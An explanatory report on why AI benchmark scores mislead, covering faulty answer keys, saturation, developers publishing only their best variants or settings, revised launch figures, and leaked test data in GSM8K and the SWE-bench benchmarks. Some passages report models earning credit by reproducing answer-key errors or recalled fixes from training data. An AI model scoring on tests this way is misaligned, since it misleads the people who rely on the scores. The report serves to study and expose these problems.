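### What the last few points consist of

Most benchmarks have a true ceiling below 100% because some of their questions are faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors, such as accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00".

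In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, they removed or corrected 30 of the 300 questions they sampled. One of the 30 describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the listed answer is 2. The paper's counts are minimums because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the answer key.

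In SVAMP and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rates developers had reported for leading models, so those models must have got credit on some faulty questions. A model will sometimes have guessed what an ambiguous question meant. But if the answer key is wrong, a model gets credit only by giving the same wrong answer.

Harder benchmarks can have more errors, because fewer people can check the answers. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, at first estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, based on second reviews of a random sample. In June 2026 it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

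The changelog on that page explains the figure. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147. The share was similar in the hardest tier, where it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". If all of them had changed the correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the original version, and nobody could have honestly won a prize for reaching 80%. After the correction, every model's score rose and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier, so the top scores were already nearing the ceiling when the corrected benchmark came out.

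Low scores can hide saturation in the same way. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to struggle. They traced 308 errors and attributed 194 to the questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

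They then repaired or dropped the faulty questions and scored the models again. The table gives each model's average score before and after, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

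On PHYBench, a mixture of school, university and Olympiad-style problems, Gemini originally scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly led and all three models were within 3 points of each other. Most of the original gap came from a grader that compared the form of the answers. Anyone applying the saturation index to the original scores would have concluded that PHYBench separated the models well.

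On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the spread between the models roughly doubled by contrast. Some of the increase may be due to their scaffolds, since Gemini had no tools in the new runs and the other two models did.

The original and corrected CritPt scores aren't directly comparable either, because the original covers 70 problems and the corrected one only 54. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems before anyone reworded them, when graded against answers the physicists had worked out themselves. Most of the increase therefore came from changing how the answers were obtained and graded, and a smaller part came from repairing the questions.

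### How a ceiling encourages narrow optimisation

Near a benchmark's ceiling, a real gain in ability can raise the score only a little. Practice, formatting and luck can still change the score, so a developer who needs one more point has more reason than before to look for it there.

Small differences are also easy to advertise as large ones. A developer whose model goes from 95% to 96% can truthfully say it makes a fifth fewer errors, though on GPQA Diamond the improvement is only two questions. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another, and gives the next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3%. A developer can produce a one-point lead even more easily by making repeated attempts and choosing among them.

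Differences in how people run the test can change scores by far more than that. In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt. Two developers' own figures for a saturated benchmark are therefore almost useless for judging whose model is better.

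A threshold near the ceiling creates a further problem, because it can reward a model for learning the benchmark's mistakes. If a share e of the questions has a wrong key, a system that always answers correctly scores

highest honest score = 1 − e.

If the answer key is wrong for 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and the threshold is 97%, a system that never makes a mistake scores 95% and fails. A worse system can pass with 97.5% by getting 930 of the other 950 questions right and giving the key's wrong answer on 45 of the 50.

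A model could learn an answer key's mistakes from leaked answers, or from practice questions written by people who make the same mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes answer keys that repeatedly treat percentage growth or depreciation as linear. A model can learn a consistent error like that without seeing the test.

The best evidence that this happens comes from image recognition. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rescored recent systems using new, more careful labels for ImageNet's test images. The systems' gains were substantially smaller than on the original labels, which suggests that part of the late progress on ImageNet had come from fitting the quirks of the original labelling. Some gains remained, so the later systems were still better at recognising images, but by less than their original scores implied.

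Checking a second benchmark may not expose the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and in other sources reappear in later benchmarks built from those sources, sometimes across many variants of one question. A model that has learned such an error can score points for it several times, and readers may mistake the agreement between benchmarks for independent confirmation.

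Faulty grading distorts training as well as measurement. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for a flawed benchmark may reinforce wrong answers and penalise correct reasoning. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using, also had faulty tests. A developer who trained a model to pass them would have been teaching it to write code that met their accidental requirements.

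### When a full score means the task is solved

Saturation can also mean that top models can do the task, provided the benchmark is valid and its answer key is right. Akhtar and colleagues accept that such a task may count as solved. A threshold meant to show that a system can do a specific task doesn't need to rank the systems that pass.

The physics audit illustrates this more favourable reading. Once the physicists had removed the faults, the leading models were much better at well-posed physics problems than their published scores had suggested. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) takes a similar view of progress more widely. It calls short, text-only, easily graded reasoning tests obsolete for the strongest models, and suggests moving to longer projects, visual tasks or problems that no human has solved.

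But when a model scores 95%, the missing 5% may not all be noise. Vendrow and colleagues found real failures among the faulty questions they removed. Early in 2025, most of the models they tested misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which "got full of ink". They answered that the pen was full of ink, instead of the coffee. Developers had little reason to look for such failures, because they tend to stop using a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%.

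Reliability can lag behind ability too. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% at least once in four attempts but averaged 79% on a single attempt. On one question, it found the three numbers it needed in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

Solving a benchmark also shows ability only on the kind of task it contains. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents similar to those that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents had not fully solved any of the physics problems when the paper was published in September 2026.

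## Which results were reported and which were left out

Even when a benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones, readers see only the results the developer chose to publish. The developer may have tested many versions of a model, on many benchmarks and at several settings. Publishing only the best result can take a model past a threshold without making it more capable.

### The best of five variants

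In the earlier example of passing by luck, a system with a true accuracy of 84% faced a threshold of 85% on 200 grids. On a test of 500 questions, the same system would get 420 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.84 × 0.16) ≈ 8.2 questions.

It needs 425, so it would reach 85% about 29% of the time.

Now suppose a developer tests five variants of a model, meaning versions that differ in, say, the last stage of training. All five have a true accuracy of 84%, and the developer publishes the best score. If their errors are independent,

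chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − 0.29)^5 ≈ 82%.

The published variant is no better than the other four. If the developer tested it on 500 new questions, its chance of passing would again be 29%. Passing by luck is much rarer on a longer test. With 5,000 questions, one variant would pass about 3% of the time and the best of five about 13%.

Independent errors are the worst case, because a developer then gains the most from testing several variants of one model. In practice, variants tend to get the same questions wrong, and the more closely their scores move together, the less the developer gains.

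| Correlation between the variants' scores | Chance that the best of five reaches 85% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 1 | 29% |

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how large a lead over a rival has to be to be credible when a developer has secretly tested several variants. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders rarely know how correlated the variants are.

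Even with access to the variants, the correlation is hard to estimate. For one family of small models, Yang and Chen got 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The average weights both benchmarks equally, although one has 1,319 questions and the other has 14,042. The shorter benchmark is noisier and accounts for 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants' errors overlap much less on it. When Yang and Chen also treated the choice of subjects in the longer benchmark as random, the correlation rose to 0.92.

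They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher model was better, even if its developer had tested only one variant. For the few leads that look solid at first, it matters whether the developer tested several variants and reported only the best.

Yang and Chen's correction assumes the developer had a fixed set of variants. It doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to design the next variant, which is probably closer to how a team trying to pass a threshold would work.

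### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over hidden variants concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. A developer could test variants privately and publish only the best one's score. In a sample of contests between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

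To see how much a developer could gain by submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

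The size of the benefit is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two inconsistent results: about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time.

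The experiment with identical copies supports a figure closer to LMArena's, at least for the gain from luck alone. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, publishing the better of two identical copies raises the score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 21. The gain would be larger if the variants really differed, but part of it would then reflect voters' real preference for the chosen model.

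Private testing also gives developers more of the arena's prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the Maverick people could download ranked 32nd. Many models on the leaderboard have similar scores, so ranks exaggerate the difference, but Meta had submitted a different model from the one it released.

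The experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the organisers adjusted for style, it fell from second place to fifth. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied training on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

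The arena's rules have changed since then. In September 2025 the organisers introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had tested anonymously before release (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The tag stays until enough people have voted on the released model. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lists only models that the public can use. A developer who wants a score listed shortly before full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

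Developers may still test several unreleased variants, get the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every variant's score and setting a public limit, such as three private variants at a time, but the policy does neither.

Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because they weren't used to choose the variant. But if Arena pools them with an equal number of earlier votes, half of the original bias remains. Fresh votes also don't correct for a style that voters like, since new voters will probably like it too.

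### Choosing the benchmarks and the rivals

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally capable models were tested on twenty benchmarks, each would score higher on about ten. If each developer published only the results where its own model scored higher, both models could appear to win every benchmark reported.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the main announcements that 11 leading developers made for 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the releases they analysed, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

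Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. xAI listed it under coding for one model and under "Cost-efficient Intelligence" for another.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their data show that models are hard to compare using announcements alone. The data are weaker evidence of cherry-picking, because the researchers could not see which results developers had withheld. The study also excluded model cards, which are more technical and might contain results missing from the announcements. Some of the variation in benchmarks is also legitimate, since a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code.

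The choice of rival models can matter as much as the choice of benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed its new model at 74.1% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the highest score in that row. But the table had no column for Meta's models, and Meta had published a score of 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week. OpenAI did include benchmarks on which a rival beat Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, for example, it listed Astra at 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

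The scores a company lists for rivals' models often come from another source. Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published that week in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. The two companies must have run different versions of the test or used very different settings.

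Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the test conditions match. The problem comes when a developer tunes the setup for its own new model but uses older results or lower settings for its rivals.

### More attempts and more reasoning

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A developer can therefore raise a score by allowing several attempts and counting a question as solved if any of them succeeds. Researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a question with probability p each time and its attempts are independent,

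pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and four attempts, that is 94%.

Extra attempts usually raise a score by less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four.

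GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI published both figures for both models, which allows a fair comparison. Comparing Astra's 99.2% with Sol's single-attempt score of 55.9% would have made a 32-point lead look like 43 points.

Another approach is majority voting, in which the model answers each question several times and the developer submits the most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time on each independent attempt would be right about 68% of the time with five votes. A model that is right 40% of the time would fall to about 32%, because voting reinforces whichever answer the model favours.

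Majority voting can help ordinary users if they are willing to pay for five answers instead of one. Pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer may be able to do that by running the code, but a patient asking about a symptom probably can't tell which answer is right.

Many models also let users choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's post, each score is the highest the model achieved at any of these settings. More reasoning often helps, so the highest score partly reflects what the model can do at its best. But choosing the highest score also favours lucky results, as publishing the best of several variants does.

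The comparison is worse when only one model gets the highest setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes a reasonable way to avoid this. It uses rivals' scores at their maximum reasoning setting where possible, and the best available reasoning results otherwise.

### The figures OpenAI revised

Launch figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The table compares five figures in the first copy with those in a version from 10 September.

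| Figure | First copy | Later on 3 September | 4 September | 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

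For a time, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics appeared to be 20 points instead of 10. Other changes helped rivals on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, where Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, said late changes are normal because the settings are still changing before a launch.

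All five figures in the table ended at their original values, which fits a hurried correction better than a deliberate attempt to inflate Astra's results. The hallucination figures are hard to judge any further because, as Reuel and Hardy noted, OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't even give the number of questions in that test.

The mathematics test is small. The published percentages almost exactly fit a set of 41 problems, so the fall in Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78% probably represents four fewer correct answers.

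The software vulnerability results show how a low score for an older model can make a new one look better. Sol had two reported scores, 5.5% and 11.5%. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first but only about three and a half times the second. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers could not buy. The table still shows 5.5%, but a footnote in the later post attributes that score to a limit of 300 steps, which it says customers using Sol's maximum setting would not face.

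### Details to look for beside a score

Readers can check whether a developer's published details rule out the main kinds of selection, even though they can't see the results that were left out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* gives several such details. Unless otherwise noted, its Gemini scores come from single attempts, without majority voting, at the default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. Google DeepMind averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce noise.

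The number of attempts means little without the scoring method, since four attempts might be reported as an average, a majority vote or a pass@4 score. The reader also needs to know how many variants the developer tested and whether the published score is for the one customers can use. A comparison should list the reasoning setting for every model.

The cost of a run helps show whether the tested setup resembles ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning cost $26,098, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Few customers would spend that much on a set of puzzles, although a company might spend it on a valuable research problem.

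A score needs a margin of error. A score of 85% on 500 questions has a usual 95% margin of about 3 points either way, even if the developer tested only one variant. If the developer tested five, the simplest check is to run the chosen variant once more on new questions and use only that score.

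## Whether the test questions or answers leaked

Running a chosen model again on new questions removes the luck from its score only if those questions weren't in its training data. Language models learn from much of the public web, and most benchmarks are posted there. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by reading the answer key beforehand. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains an AI system's score, because they can't check its training data.

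### How test items get into training data

The simplest way for test questions and answers to leak into training data is through a web crawl. A developer who downloads web pages for training will also collect any benchmark material on those pages, unless a filter removes it.

Benchmarks made from real software are especially prone to leaks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, asks models to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in popular open-source projects, so later versions of the code often contain the answer. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories (the online stores of a project's code) in The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training models on code. More than half of the fixes were still present in those repositories. A developer who trains on up-to-date code will therefore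 train on many of the answers without downloading the benchmark.

People also repost benchmark questions, explain the solutions and add test items to collections used for fine-tuning (a later round of training on selected examples). *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) argues that a popular benchmark can be heavily exposed this way even if leaks are rare in the training data as a whole.

Images can leak too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview leaves out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. According to *Section 6*, a set of online notes on that document, many of its images were in the training data because they also appear in textbooks and on homework sites.

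Developers commonly filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this misses paraphrases. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many pages James writes a year if he sends three-page letters to two friends twice a week. A web page about Ana, who sends two cousins three pages each every Monday and Friday, could contain the same problem in different words, with the same answer of 624 pages. This also happens with code. When Wu and colleagues switched their detector to exact matching, it caught 65% of leaked fixes in one test, down from 98%.

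All of this can happen by accident, but a developer can also train on a test deliberately. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both kinds of leak look like real improvement on the measurements made during training. Tests of the finished model can't establish intent either; that would take evidence from the company's data records or staff. Intent matters for judging the developer's honesty, but an accidental leak can inflate a score just as much as a deliberate one.

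*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how much a deliberate leak raised a small model's scores. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included six whole benchmarks three times over. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, but the second copy got only 40% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which it had seen three times. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

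Leaks into the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can matter too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics benchmark to the pretraining data of very small models. A single copy lowered their error below the level the researchers' fitted curve predicted for unlimited training on uncontaminated data. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to frontier models.

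### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test, but usually only the developer can do this. Outsiders can search the web instead, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A match shows that a question was available online, but not that a model trained on it or remembers it. Finding no match doesn't rule out a paraphrase.

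Wu and colleagues found a way to infer exposure without seeing the training data. They give a model the beginnings of code snippets that recur in one repository but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If the model completes enough of them exactly, it has probably trained on that repository. They then check whether the fix was in the repository's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This worked well on three open models whose training data they could check. A positive result shows that the model probably saw the fix, but not that the model used it.

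Another method asks the model to recite part of a test item. The MMLU study hid one of the answer options and asked the model to supply it. Across six models, its recall tests flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions, against a random baseline of 5%. That probably overstates memorisation, because a model that knows a subject well can often write a plausible wrong option without having seen the original. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%, but scored zero on a test of exact recall.

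Recall tests therefore need a comparison with material the model is less likely to have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three recent models guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for files outside it. The gap is better evidence of a leak than the 76% alone.

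Reciting an answer is stronger evidence of a leak than failing to recite it is evidence against one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' successful solutions on its own coding tasks with the original programmers' and found no sign of word-for-word copying, but a model that remembers where a bug was can still write the fix differently. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the model in several separate sessions, on the theory that remembered solutions will vary less than reasoned ones. An easy problem may have only one natural solution, though, so a model could repeat it without having remembered it.

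Researchers can also compare questions written before and after a model's training cutoff, but the newer questions may be harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer tasks from another benchmark, SWE-rebench. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks come from different collections. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead checks whether scores on a benchmark shift relative to scores on other benchmarks after its release. This method can't separate the effect of leaked questions from the effect of practice on similar tasks.

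Rewording a question changes how it looks but not the task. If the score falls, the model may have relied on the original wording. But a light rewording can miss a leak. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified lowered success by 0 to 2 percentage points, while renaming the files, functions and other parts of the code lowered it by 6.0 to 7.4. A model can also answer reworded questions correctly yet fail on new ones, so *ConStat* (2024) uses both reworded questions and comparable new ones.

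### GSM1k, a matched new test

The strongest check available to outsiders is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare models' scores on the two. The best-known example is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built in 2024. Its design is still a good one to follow, though its results are now out of date. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) used it to measure how much GSM8K scores overstated models' ability.

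The team hired people to write new problems without help from any language model, and showed them three GSM8K problems of the required difficulty. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the reviews, and the team kept 1,205 of those, chosen so that the sizes of their answers matched GSM8K's.

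The two tests were hard to tell apart. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The table shows three of the largest drops and the results for three leading models of the time.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
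|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Even the models with large drops had learned real arithmetic. Math-Shepherd, for example, solved three quarters of the new problems. The leading models showed little or no inflation. But for scores near 90%, the difference between the two tests has a margin of error of about 2 points, so slight inflation could have gone unnoticed.

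The drops also depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Leaked questions were probably only part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests they had seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on synthetic solutions passed on GSM8K's reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed very little inflation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

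A matched test is also useful for only a limited time. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Even before that, they had to send the questions to companies' servers to test commercial models.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It must change the code so that hidden tests of the fix pass and existing features still work. Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, kept 500, and released them in August 2024.

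On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the two reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in one problem whose description covered a single bug while its tests covered three.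 The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to audited problems, which were difficult for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. If those 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

The faulty tests also helped expose the leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but the tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best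 score.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them to the models, so another model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

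OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Chen and colleagues later estimated this for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each task description to the model piece by piece and looked for details it had not been told. Every model showed clear signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific code or test details on more than 18%.

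### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as the replacement. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* compared Opus 4.7 (64.3%) with GPT-5.4 (57.7%) and Claude Mythos Preview (77.8%) on SWE-bench Pro.

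Signs of leakage soon appeared there too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI attached a warning about "evidence of memorization" to the SWE-bench Pro score in its launch post for GPT-5.5 that April. Anthropic reported in its post for Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

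A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with that many broken tasks. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks were too easy to pass, mainly because their tests check too little. If every other broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair or unstated requirements. It may have guessed those requirements or reproduced the original fix from its training data. OpenAI's audit looked for faulty tasks and does not estimate how much leakage contributed to the score.

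Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. OpenAI has not named another public benchmark as the successor, and now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Whether leaks still matter for the strongest models

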